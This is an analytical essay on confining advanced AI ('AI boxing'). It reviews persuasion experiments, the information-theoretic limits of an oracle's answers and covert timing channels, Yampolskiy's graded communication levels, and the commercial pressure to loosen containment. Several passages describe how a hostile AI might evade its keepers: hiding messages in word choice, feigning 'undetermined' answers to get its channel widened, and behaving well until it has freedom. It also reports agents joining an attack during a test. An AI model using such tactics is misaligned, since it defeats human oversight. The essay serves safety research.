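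Yudkowsky assumed that if a human could talk his way out, a smarter machine could too. Today's models are not superintelligent, but they already persuade better than expert humans, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, software randomly matched each participant with an AI or a human, without revealing which, to discuss a UK policy by text. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

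The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies themselves, had three weeks' notice and could win a £1,000 prize. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The table shows how far each group moved people and how much further the AI models moved them.

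| Persuaders | Shift relative to the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, shifted opinion by about 13 or 14 points. In the first two experiments, no individual human did better than the AI average once the researchers had allowed for chance. Among participants who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied to them was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false.

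*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) tested persuasion on people who had a reason to be careful, because they were paid for correct answers in a quiz. Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone. The rest answered while a human or a language model tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The language model was more persuasive than the humans, even though they were also playing for money. Like a quiz taker, a keeper may listen to the AI because he doesn't know the answer himself.

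### From opinion to action

A keeper who comes to believe that an AI should be released won't always release it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 adults in the UK using real petitions. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, a short conversation with a model that argued for the petition raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points, compared with a control group that talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

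The researchers also varied the models and their instructions, and in both experiments the correlation between how much a version changed opinions and how many signatures it gained was close to zero. A large shift in opinion in the other studies is therefore a poor guide to how many keepers would unlock a box.

Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. If the same holds for keepers, an AI might soften the views of one who firmly opposed release but still fail to get him to act. It would be more likely to succeed with a keeper who already leaned towards release, and a company with commercial reasons to connect its AI to the internet might employ several such keepers.

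The result was similar for donations. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person relative to the control group, while professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years, raised them by less than 7 pence. But a pound is a very small stake, and signing a petition takes only a minute and an email address.

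In the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, which had 120 participants, the decisions were closer to a keeper's. One was whether to give an AI access to all of the user's personal files. Across the decisions, an AI with a hidden goal got the choice it wanted 65.4% of the time when users had no protection. Unlike a keeper, these users had no particular reason to suspect the AI.

### The warned keeper

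Warnings seem to help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers randomly chose some participants to read a general warning before talking to a model that would try to change their views. In one of the studies, a third group also learned the model's particular motives. The warning gave people some protection, though not necessarily complete protection.

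A warned keeper still has to recognise an attempt. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports online shopping experiments with 2,012 people. When a chatbot covertly steered shoppers towards sponsored products, only 22.3% of them reported noticing any bias. The shoppers had not been warned, so a warned keeper might do better. But an AI that wanted its keepers to build something harmful would not need to mention release, so a keeper warned only about requests for release might miss the attempt.

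None of these experiments measured whether a person who knows that an AI may be dangerous will give up a safeguard against it. The results also can't be converted into a probability of release, because an average shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everybody moved a little and nobody changed sides, or that a few people changed their minds completely. A keeper has a clear rule to follow and perhaps colleagues to consult, which should make him harder to persuade than a paid volunteer with a mild opinion about a policy. But a keeper might talk for months to an AI much cleverer than these models, whereas the volunteers talked to theirs for a few minutes.

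The trend across models helps only a little with that last difference. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. If that trend continued, a model trained with ten thousand times the computing would gain between six and seven points, far short of taking over a human mind. But they also found a gap of 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training, so persuasiveness doesn't depend on scale alone. Because all these models learned from human writing, the trend can't rule out that a superintelligence would find much better ways to persuade, though those who think it would have some burden to explain why persuasion would suddenly become easy.

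Most of the measured effect also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

A laboratory could require a wait of several months between a keeper's decision to release the AI and the release itself, with the AI silent throughout. The AI-box games could not test such a rule, because the AI's player could skip any waiting period. A delay wouldn't help if the keeper acted on harmful advice right away, and the laboratory would have to do without the AI's answers during the wait.

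The same researchers tested a narrower channel. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters but still did about as well as they did. It shifted opinion by nearly ten points, around 30% less than without the limits. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the shorter messages.

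## How much an answer can carry: bits, free choice and value

When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI's replies to a debater's length and speed, it became about 30% less persuasive. Keepers who want to narrow the channel further need a way to measure it. Word count is a poor measure because a single word could be any of tens of thousands. Information theory instead counts the answers the AI could have given, whatever their length.

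### Counting the possible answers

If the AI must choose its answer from a set A with |A| members, one answer carries at most log₂|A| bits, and n answers carry at most n × log₂|A|. Each extra answer multiplies the number of possible sequences by |A|, and the logarithm turns that multiplication into addition. For example, two answers from a set of three can come out in nine ways, and log₂ 9 is twice log₂ 3.

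| Form of the answer | Possible answers | Most it can carry (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.58 |
| A probability in thousandths, from 0 to 1 | 1,001 | 10 |
| Twenty answers of yes, no or undetermined | 3.5 billion | 32 |
| A page of ordinary English | too many to list | 3,000 to 6,000 |

The last figure is a rough estimate. A page of 500 words has about 3,000 characters, and if the AI could put any letter or a space in each position, the page could carry about 14,000 bits. A page that has to read as normal English carries much less, because English is so predictable that each character carries only a bit or two.

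An answer carries the maximum number of bits only if the reader thought every possible answer equally likely. A keeper who is already 99% sure of a "yes" learns less than a tenth of a bit on average. The maximum is still the right figure for safety, because the keepers don't know how the AI will choose its answers. The maximum for n answers also holds when the keepers base each question on the previous answer, because it covers every sequence of answers they could receive.

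The calculation goes wrong if the keepers overlook some of the AI's possible outputs. An AI that can say "yes", "no" or nothing has three answers to choose from. If it can also choose the second at which it replies, within a ten-minute window, it has 1,200 ways of saying "yes" or "no". Its one-bit answer now carries more than ten bits, nearly all of them in the timing. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a 2010 essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes putting a filter between the AI and its owner to prevent this. The filter accepts a message only during the first ten minutes and always reports the result after exactly ten.

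Engineers usually give the capacity of a channel as a rate, in bits per second or per use. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, show how a rate can mislead. They describe a channel that takes one tick of a clock to send its first bit, two ticks for the second, four for the third and so on. Its capacity is zero, because over the long run the rate falls towards nothing, yet it sends four bits without error in the first 15 ticks. Another channel could send 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards, and its capacity would also be zero. Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a "small message criterion", which lays down how long a message a system may leak, how accurately and in what time. (They also object to calling capacity "bandwidth", which in engineering is a range of frequencies, but writers on AI use the word loosely.)

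For an oracle, too, the total can matter more than the rate. One yes-or-no answer a day would add up to 3,652 bits over ten years, or about a page of English.

### One ceiling for help and harm

The ceiling applies to everything in an answer, whatever its purpose. Suppose the keepers want the AI to pick the best of a million candidate drugs, which takes about 20 bits. The AI could use the same 20 bits to send a short password to an accomplice, or to name a drug that suits its own plans. A rule about the form of the answer can't allow the best drug while blocking the AI's favourite, because each is a number between one and a million. If the keepers allow only ten bits, the AI can narrow the field to about a thousand drugs, which the keepers will have to test themselves.

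This loss begins only when the channel's capacity falls to about the amount of information the keepers need. A full page about the best drug can carry thousands of bits beyond the 20 that identify it. The keepers could cut all the extra bits and still learn the drug's name, but they would lose the explanation, which they may need to check the choice.

Security engineers have faced the same difficulty when a useful signal and a secret one share a channel. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database in which a change to a record goes through only if every user with a copy agrees. A spy with a high clearance can send secrets to an accomplice with a low one by voting on the accomplice's changes, refusing to send a 1 and agreeing to send a 0. The system can blur these signals by adding random refusals, but honest users then have to keep resubmitting their changes.

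By their formulas, random refusals make the system less useful roughly as fast as they make it more secure. In a system of fifteen users with no random refusals, the spy can send one bit per attempt. If each user refuses at random 10% of the time, the spy can send only about 0.15 bits per attempt, but an honest change takes about five attempts to go through. At 30%, the leak falls to about 0.005 bits per attempt, and an honest change takes about 211 attempts.

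Let V(b) be the value of b bits of answers and R(b) the risk from the influence those bits give the AI. Both are zero when b is zero, and both may be very large in open conversation. To escape the tradeoff, the AI's keepers would have to find some b for which V(b) justifies the cost of building and guarding the machine while R(b) stays within what they can accept. Critics deny that any such b exists for a superintelligence.

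This is a strong claim, because a single bandwidth that works would refute it. Few critics put it so plainly. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* comes close when it warns that with a clever enough machine "you should be really, really scared of letting it say anything at all". But the essay then recommends a single bit, because people can think through everything the machine could do with it. *The AGI Containment Problem*, a set of slides on confining artificial general intelligence, lists asking only a few multiple-choice questions among its "expensive strategies", and gives the similar reason that such a small output has no room for hidden messages or tricks.

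Neither V nor R depends on the number of bits alone. Two answers of the same length can differ greatly in how much choice they leave the AI and in the importance of the decisions they lead to.

### Long answers with little free choice

Free choice is the part of an answer that the question and the keepers' checks leave for the AI to decide. If M different answers would satisfy the question and pass the checks, the AI has log₂ M bits of free choice, however long the answers are.

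Suppose the keepers ask for the prime factors of a 600-digit number, in ascending order. The answer is about 2,000 bits long, but only one such list exists, and the keepers can quickly confirm that the factors are prime and multiply to the right number. The AI can decide only whether to answer. Suppose the keepers then ask which of the roughly 20,000 human genes to study next in order to slow ageing. This answer needs only about 14 bits, but the AI can choose all of them because the keepers have no quick way to tell whether its answer is the best one.

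Unlike Lampson's customer, who can work out his own bill, an oracle's keepers can't work out its answers for themselves. With factoring they don't need to, because an answer is far easier to check than to find. Mathematical proofs are almost as good, since a computer can check them, but a theorem usually has many proofs, so the oracle can choose which one to give.

Most questions leave the AI some choice of both wording and content. If a report has fifty places where either of two words would work equally well, the AI can write it in about a quadrillion ways that all mean the same thing. Those choices could carry a fifty-bit message to an accomplice who knew the code, but they would have little effect on a keeper who didn't. The keeper is in more danger from the AI's choice of which facts to mention and which course to recommend.

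The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, points out that an AI can make such choices to influence its programmers. *The AGI Containment Problem* accordingly rates information as safer to look at when the AI controls it less directly. It also favours outputs that the AI has optimised for a known goal other than persuasion.

*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* tries to remove free choice altogether. The essay imagines a genie in a bottle who wants to destroy humanity, but wants even more to be released into its own world rather than destroyed. Its owner wants a proof of a theorem. Even a valid proof might contain an encoded threat, so a filter checks the proof and reports only whether it is valid. The owner frees the genie if the proof is valid, destroys it if not, and conjures a new one for the next question.

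The owner first asks for a proof one symbol long, then two symbols, and so on until a genie succeeds. The next genie has to find a proof of that length that begins with 0. If it fails, another tries for one that begins with 1, and the owner fixes each remaining symbol in the same way. This takes about two questions per bit and yields the shortest proof the genies could find, or the first in order if several are equally short. No genie chooses which proof the owner gets, because each can only succeed or fail at finding a correct proof of the form requested.

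But each genie can still decide whether to answer. If enough of them pretended to fail, the search would pass over the shortest proof and could end at one the genies preferred. The scheme relies on each genie caring more about its own fate than about any such plan, and the essay's author could not prove that a rational agent would behave that way. After readers objected, the author added a note conceding that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

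An answer can also be harmful even when the AI had no say in it. The essay concedes that almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity. In that case, even a perfectly neutral search would almost certainly find a deadly cure.

### What a bit is worth

Researchers in quantitative information flow, the study of how much secret information programs leak, found that the number of bits leaked was a poor guide to the harm a leak could do. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012) introduced the gain function to address this in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*. A gain function g(w, x) gives the benefit of guessing w when the secret is x. The receiver makes the guess with the highest expected gain, first without the leaked information and then with it, and the improvement in expected gain measures the leak. An analyst can choose a function that rewards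 only an exact guess, or one that also rewards a near miss or a correct guess within three tries.

*Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, 2013) compares two programs from earlier work by Geoffrey Smith. One reveals an entire secret an eighth of the time. The other always reveals everything except the last three bits, which leaves eight possibilities. If the secret is long, a thief with one guess has about one chance in eight with either program. With three guesses he does better with the second program, since he can try three of the eight possibilities. But if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, he would prefer the first, because he knows when he has the whole secret and can avoid guessing when he doesn't.

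The measured size of a leak also depends on whether the receiver's improvement is expressed as a ratio or a difference. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, consider a database of 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, and a program that reveals the password of one user picked at random. A thief who wants any one password has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing it before the program runs and is certain to have one afterwards. For a thief who needs all 1,000 passwords at once, the chance rises from 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹⁰. Both chances improve by a factor of 1,024, so the leak is ten bits in each case, but the second thief is still almost certain to fail. Alvim and colleagues therefore also measure a leak by the difference between the receiver's expected gains before and after it. They note that these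 gains can be sums of money, with losses as negative numbers.

The same method works for an oracle if the guess is an action and the secret is a fact about the world. Suppose the oracle's keepers have a power station design that is equally likely to be sound or flawed. The table gives their gains in billions of dollars.

| Decision | Design is sound | Design is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Build it | +10 | −100 |
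| Don't build it | 0 | 0 |

Without advice, the keepers should not build, because building would lose them $45 billion on average. An honest AI could tell them in one bit whether the design was sound. They would then build only if it was, for an average gain of $5 billion. If they were extending a house instead, and every figure in the table were a million times smaller, the bit would be worth $5,000.

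Now suppose the AI reverses every answer and the keepers trust it. They will build only if the design is flawed, and will lose $50 billion on average. The lying AI also conveys exactly one bit, so counting bits can't distinguish it from an honest one. Someone who knew it always lied could reverse its answers and do as well as with an honest AI. Keepers who don't know which kind they have should follow the advice only if they put the chance of a liar below one in eleven (about 9%).

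The theory of leaks leaves out this danger. Chatzikokolakis assumes that the receiver knows how a program's output depends on the secret, which is reasonable for a thief who has studied the program. On that assumption, extra information can't reduce the receiver's expected gain, because he can always ignore it. Alvim and colleagues note that a leak measured as a difference is never negative. The keepers of a confined AI don't know how its answers depend on the truth, which is much of the reason they confined it.

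Limiting the bits gives the keepers some protection. Alvim and colleagues rely on a result they call the "Miracle Theorem", which implies that an output of b bits can multiply the receiver's expected gain by at most 2ᵇ, as long as no gain is negative. This holds whatever the receiver wants and already believes. They also prove that a channel's capacity limits what it can leak through connections nobody foresaw. In an example they take from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, somebody knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman, so statistics about Lithuanian women would reveal his height.

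Similar arithmetic limits what an AI can achieve by choosing its answer. Suppose it has 1,024 possible answers, and one picked at random would lead to disaster one time in a billion. The most dangerous answer would then lead to disaster at most about one time in a million, because its risk can't exceed the sum of all 1,024 risks. For a page of English, there are at least 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible answers, so the same calculation gives no useful limit.

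The limit is also useless for the power station, even though the answer is only one bit. Choosing "sound" or "flawed" at random would already lead trusting keepers to build a flawed station a quarter of the time. Short answers protect people when almost any answer would be harmless, but some questions are so important that a wrong answer would be a disaster.

### The Orange Book's tolerable leaks

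Long before the debate about superintelligence, the US Defense Department had to decide how much leakage to tolerate. Its criteria for judging secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book, first appeared in August 1983, and the department adopted them as a standard in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, gives figures for how much a system may leak.

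The guideline classed a covert channel as "high" if it could carry more than 100 bits per second. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if secrets could leave it as fast as a terminal printed text. Channels below one bit per second were acceptable in most settings. Where possible, a system also had to be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds, so that its administrators could detect a serious leak and deal with it. The guideline allowed these leaks because closing them often slows the system for its legitimate users.

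One bit per second is 86,400 bits a day, or roughly 14 to 29 pages of English. That rate may be tolerable when the secrets are large, since a thief would need about three months to copy a megabyte. It is much less tolerable when they are short. For example, the 56-bit key used by the standard American cipher of the time would leak in under a minute. Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion is meant for cases like this.

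An oracle that answered a yes-or-no question every two seconds would be comfortably within the acceptable rate, and its keepers could ask it 43,200 questions a day. Anyone worried about a superintelligence would find this far too generous. The Orange Book set its limit for stolen data, and the harm from stolen data usually grows with the amount stolen. The harm from advice depends on what people do with it, and one answer may be enough to cause all of that harm, as with the power station. A slower channel gives the keepers more time to check each answer, but that helps only if they can check it.

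Recording the answers is not much of a safeguard either. Nobody should be using a covert channel, so an administrator who finds one in use knows that something is wrong. An oracle's channel is meant to be used, so its keepers would have to look for trouble by judging whether the advice was good, and they wanted a superintelligence to make that judgment for them.

Security engineers can sometimes reduce a leak without giving up much performance, when the secret travels in something that legitimate users don't need. Moskowitz and Kang describe a device called the "pump", which passes messages from a low-security program to a high-security one and sends back a receipt for each. Without the pump, the high-security program could leak secrets by varying how long it took to send receipts. The pump stores each message and sends the receipt itself, after a partly random delay based on the high-security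 program's recent average response time. The sender still gets confirmation that its message is safe, but most of the secret signal in the timing is lost.

A pump could do the same for the timing of an oracle's replies, but not for their content, because random noise that spoiled a manipulative recommendation would also spoil a sound one.

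## Graded restrictions on communication and the pressure to loosen them

If an oracle's keepers can't remove the bad advice from its answers, they can still restrict the kinds of answers it may give. In his 2012 paper on confinement, Yampolskiy proposed a scale of restrictions that runs from free communication with anyone to no exchange with the outside world. The table lists his levels from loosest to strictest. The entries on use and risk are inferences from his definitions.

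| The AI may send | The AI may receive | What people can use it for | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything, to anyone | Anything | Any task | It can act without its keepers |
| Anything, but only inside a secured environment | Anything, inside the same environment | Almost any intellectual work | Persuasion, and flaws in the environment |
| Answers in ordinary language | Any data it asks for | Advice, explanations and designs | Persuasion and harmful advice |
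| Statements in a formal language that mean the same in any context | A large fixed library, such as an encyclopedia or all books | Proofs, programs and technical designs | Harmful designs that people build |
| A choice from a list or a definite value, with no explanation | A small set of data on one subject | Choosing among options people already have | A choice that serves the AI's purposes |
| Yes or no, at a time the keepers control | Extra data for the question | One comparison at a time | A wrong answer to an important question |
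| Nothing | Nothing, though keepers may load data before starting it | Nothing | Covert channels and a broken container |

Yampolskiy wrote that all AI researchers were working at the loosest level, since none used a security protocol. Yudkowsky's AI-box games took place at the level of ordinary language.

The strictest level makes the AI useless by design, for the reason Chalmers gave about leakproof worlds. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) restates his point in terms of secrecy, saying that completely imprisoning a machine in a virtual world amounts to classifying all information about the real one. Each looser level on Yampolskiy's scale releases some of that information.

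He wanted keepers to move between levels as gradually as possible, but the middle levels are far apart. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice among eight options carries three, but a statement in a formal language can carry thousands. The same step expands the AI's reading from data on one subject to perhaps every book in existence. The AI therefore gains room to influence its readers while also learning a great deal about them. Formal language does remove most of the AI's rhetoric, since flattery is hard to express in logical notation. Keepers could also split the step, for instance by allowing formal statements of up to a hundred bits while still withholding the additional books.

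Yampolskiy's protocol is near the strict end, allowing only yes-or-no answers to "safe questions" that people could have answered without the AI. The AI would be useless at the next stricter level, and each looser level gives it more room to hide a message or manipulate its reader. He advised against ever moving an AI to either of the two loosest levels, because the result could be disastrous and irreversible.

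### Moving an AI from one level to the next

Yampolskiy expected keepers to change levels over time, ideally starting with yes-or-no answers. If the AI seemed safe after a long time, perhaps years, the keepers would reset it to its initial state and restart it one level looser. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) presents this procedure as a way to find the best level for a given system. Yampolskiy also wanted at least two people present whenever anyone communicated with the AI, a precaution he borrowed from the control of nuclear weapons.

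Chalmers's plan to open his simulated worlds in stages is similar to Yampolskiy's procedure, but it ends by connecting the systems to physical machinery rather than stopping at conversation. It also doesn't include resets, which would presumably trouble Chalmers as much as switching off a simulation with conscious inhabitants.

The resets are meant to stop an AI from behaving well only until it has enough freedom to do harm. They would help by erasing whatever the AI had learned about its particular keepers. But the same program would start up again with the same goals each time. If it was disposed to wait for a better opportunity, it still would be, and it might guess from the form of the questions that a looser level could follow. The resets also wouldn't erase the keepers' own memory of years of good answers.

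Good behaviour at a strict level is also weak evidence, because a patient AI has nothing to gain there by behaving badly. Suppose the keepers think their AI has a 20% chance of being hostile. They expect a friendly AI to pass every trial and a hostile one that understands the procedure to pass 95% of them. After the AI passes five trials, they should still put the chance of hostility at about 16%. If they expected a hostile AI to fail half the trials, the same record would lower that chance to below 1%. How far the keepers should trust the AI therefore depends almost entirely on how good they think it is at waiting, and they can learn little about that from the trials.

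Years of testing can still expose a careless or broken AI, but the procedure works best on systems that are not clever enough to understand its purpose.

### Visible benefits and invisible risks

The main objection to any such scale is that keepers will tend to loosen the restrictions over time, because the benefit of each loosening is obvious to everyone and the added risk is invisible until something goes wrong.

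Suppose a laboratory uses a yes-or-no oracle to choose among twenty candidate drugs. Five questions are enough, but knowing the reason for the choice might save the researchers a year of tests, so they ask for permission to receive a short explanation. Their case is strong because they can name the patients who would benefit, while anyone who objects can point only to a harm that might never happen. If the explanation is excellent, the next request will be easier to make.

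Restrictions are harder to tighten again than to loosen. Armstrong and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Security Solutions for Intelligent and Complex Systems*, list dependence among the dangers of an oracle, alongside traps and social engineering. Once a hospital has reorganised its work around an oracle's detailed advice, a return to yes-or-no answers would force the hospital to stop providing some treatments. The oracle's keepers would have to impose that loss because of a suspicion.

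A determined superintelligence could also encourage its keepers to loosen the restrictions without ever mentioning release. For example, it could answer "undetermined" to questions it was able to answer, until the keepers concluded that the format was too narrow for the problem. It could also give its best work just after each concession. The keepers could then relax the limits bit by bit, through requests that each looked reasonable and that they might believe were their own idea.

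The AI-box games did not test gradual loosening, because their keepers faced one large decision in one sitting. Small decisions may well be easier to influence. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. Keepers who want better answers are in a similar position, because they already support a looser channel.

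*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for controlling AI with general human abilities, gives reasons why owners would go further and let an oracle act for itself. An AI that can act serves its owners much better than one that has to wait for somebody to read its advice. The survey's example from finance is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. A firm that insisted on approval would lose to its rivals.

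Sotala and Yampolskiy give missile defence as an example from war, where the operators of some automatic systems have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. They also report that the US military wanted to move its operators from "in the loop", where a robot can use lethal force only on a human order, to "on the loop", where the human watches and intervenes if something goes wrong. They expect the same in any field that combines high stakes, opponents and a need for quick decisions.

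They add a more personal motive, from the economist James Miller. Someone who is dying, or on the losing side of a war, might free an AI they knew to be dangerous. If they cared mainly about their own survival, even a small chance that the AI would save them could make this rational.

The argument from speed is convincing for trading and missile defence, but many of the best uses of an oracle are slow. A drug takes years to test, so waiting a week while people study the oracle's answer adds little to the total time. A laboratory that asked only about slow problems like this would face less pressure to let the AI act on its own, though it would still want explanations.

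### The cost to a competing project

*The AGI Containment Problem* says that the strictest measures seem "too burdensome" for competing projects. Babcock and colleagues therefore distinguish light, medium and heavy containment in their later guidelines, and treat the choice as a tradeoff between security and how easily people can work with the system.

Restricting the output hinders developers as well as users. One reply in *AI box question*, an internet forum discussion, points out that nobody can develop such a machine from a few short outputs, because the developers have to debug it. This is a serious practical problem for Yampolskiy's scale. An engineer looking for a fault reads logs, inspects the program's memory and runs it on test problems, and a clever enough AI could influence much of what he sees. Even if an oracle gives its official answers in single bits, its engineers may be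 receiving thousands of pages from it a day. The keepers could apply the same limits to the engineers, but then faults would take much longer to find.

The same reply adds that a secure system costs more, that its builders might still make a mistake, and that other people could steal the technology and run it without precautions. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* mentions stranger possibilities from Yampolskiy's paper, including a terrorist who frees a confined AI to cause havoc and activists who believe robots have rights.

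Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that confinement could be a long-term solution only if every successful project adopted it, at least until somebody built a safe AI. If ten projects each independently had a 90% chance of keeping to their limits, the chance that all ten would do so would be only 35%. In practice their decisions would affect one another, because a project that loosened its limits and won customers would make it harder for the other nine to keep theirs.

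*Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers the objection that nobody would bother to build a heavily contained AI. It replies that such an AI should still be enormously useful, even if its goals were only roughly right. This may well be true, but it doesn't remove the pressure from competitors. A customer choosing between two oracles compares them with each other, so the restricted one can be very useful and still lose the sale. The essay also suggests regulation to keep AI out of high-risk areas. Regulation could also reduce the competitive pressure if it bound every project equally, because no project would then lose customers by obeying it.

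### Rules fixed in advance

Keepers can guard against gradual loosening by setting the rules before the AI answers any questions. They might write down how long each level lasts, which tests the AI must pass, who has to agree to a change, and what will send the AI back to a stricter level. At that point, the people making these decisions have not yet benefited from the AI's help or heard its arguments. A researcher who later wants a longer answer has to meet a standard that somebody else set, so the strength of his own case matters less.

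The hard part is choosing the standard for loosening the restrictions. A rule that loosened them after five years of good behaviour would only formalize reliance on the weak evidence from the trials. A better rule would require something the AI can't supply by waiting, such as a reliable method for reading its goals from its internal workings. If researchers never found one, the AI would stay at the strict level indefinitely, and its owners would fall behind their competitors.

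Nobody can foresee every case, so somebody must also be able to change the rules, and that person then faces the pressure to loosen them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities, explicitly allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but the exception shows that a company can foresee the pressure, write rules to resist it, and still decide it can't promise to keep its requirements when a competitor doesn't match them.

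Keepers who expect containment to fail eventually can still get some use from a box until then. Sotala and Yampolskiy think that external restraints are likely to work on systems of limited intelligence, and that even teams who doubted the danger might use them if they were cheap. *The AGI Containment Problem* likewise favours lighter measures that a competitive project could afford. *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely*, another forum essay, describes a range of ability in which a system is advanced enough to be worth studying but can still be contained. Researchers could learn how such systems work and apply the knowledge to stronger ones.

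Turchin (2021) proposes several layers of confinement, modelled on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants, so that containment doesn't depend on any single barrier. The layers include a design that fails safely and limits on the AI's capabilities. He thinks this might contain an AI of about human level but not a superintelligence, and he advises people to use the confined AI only a limited number of times. A limit on uses addresses gradual loosening more directly than any barrier does, because keepers who will ask only ten questions have little time to grow dependent on the answers. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) similarly concludes that an AI with general abilities cannot be confined indefinitely, but that people with robust security could benefit from it in a limited way.

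A cheap box may also make people feel safer than they are. If it holds a weak system for years, its builders will be tempted to reuse it for a strong one.

Whether an imperfect box helps depends on what people would have done without it. Suppose an unconfined AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and confinement reduces that to 2%. The box removes most of the danger if the owners were going to run the AI anyway, but if they would otherwise have left it switched off, the danger rises from zero to 2%. Armstrong and Yampolskiy's key question concerns this second case. They ask whether any precautions reduce the risk enough to make it acceptable to run a confined AI when it would be wrong to run the same AI unconfined.

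### How developers connect today's models to the world

The commercial history of language models gives some idea of how strong the pressure to loosen restrictions is. In 2021, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI described in *WebGPT* a version of the language model GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the live web. They judged the danger of this access very low because the model could do little more than send search queries and follow existing links, but they warned that the risk would grow as models became more capable.

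OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without web access. Less than four months later it announced plugins, which let some users connect the model to the web, to a tool that ran code and to other companies' services. In July 2025 it introduced ChatGPT agent, which works on its own virtual computer, can fill in forms on websites and can read a user's email if the user connects it. The agent asks permission before steps with real consequences, such as a purchase. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advised people to give it only the access that each task needed, which leaves each user to decide how much access that is.

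By late 2026, more than a billion people use AI. The leading models can search the web, write and run programs, and work alone or in large teams on software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The public versions were trained on a vast amount of human writing. They started at the ordinary-language level of Yampolskiy's scale, as no major developer began with yes-or-no answers, and then moved towards the loosest level. The models start each new conversation from the same state, which resembles his reset, but developers have since added memory that carries information between conversations.

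Users loosen the limits further. Claude Code is a programming agent that normally asks before it changes a file or runs a command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let it proceed without asking in about 20% of their sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Critics of graded restrictions would expect familiarity to lead to fewer checks in this way, but the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Like the military operators in Sotala and Yampolskiy's example, they had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

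This is good evidence that useful systems attract users who want them connected and that companies respond quickly, but it is weaker evidence about what keepers would do with a machine they believed to be dangerous. The developers who gave ChatGPT web access in 2023 did not think they were connecting a superintelligence to the internet, and as far as anyone can tell they were right. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* had noted two years earlier that existing systems either made no attempt to escape or couldn't break out of their simulations. Leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so commercial pressure doesn't always lead to immediate release.

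More worryingly, access kept widening as the models became more capable. Connections that were harmless for a weak model stayed in place for its successors, and customers already expected them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined an attack on another company's systems during a test in July 2026. Because the developers had meant to keep those agents isolated, the attack is evidence about how well confinement works rather than about the pressure to loosen it. But it weakens the assumption that the people confining an AI can always return to stricter limits by deciding to.

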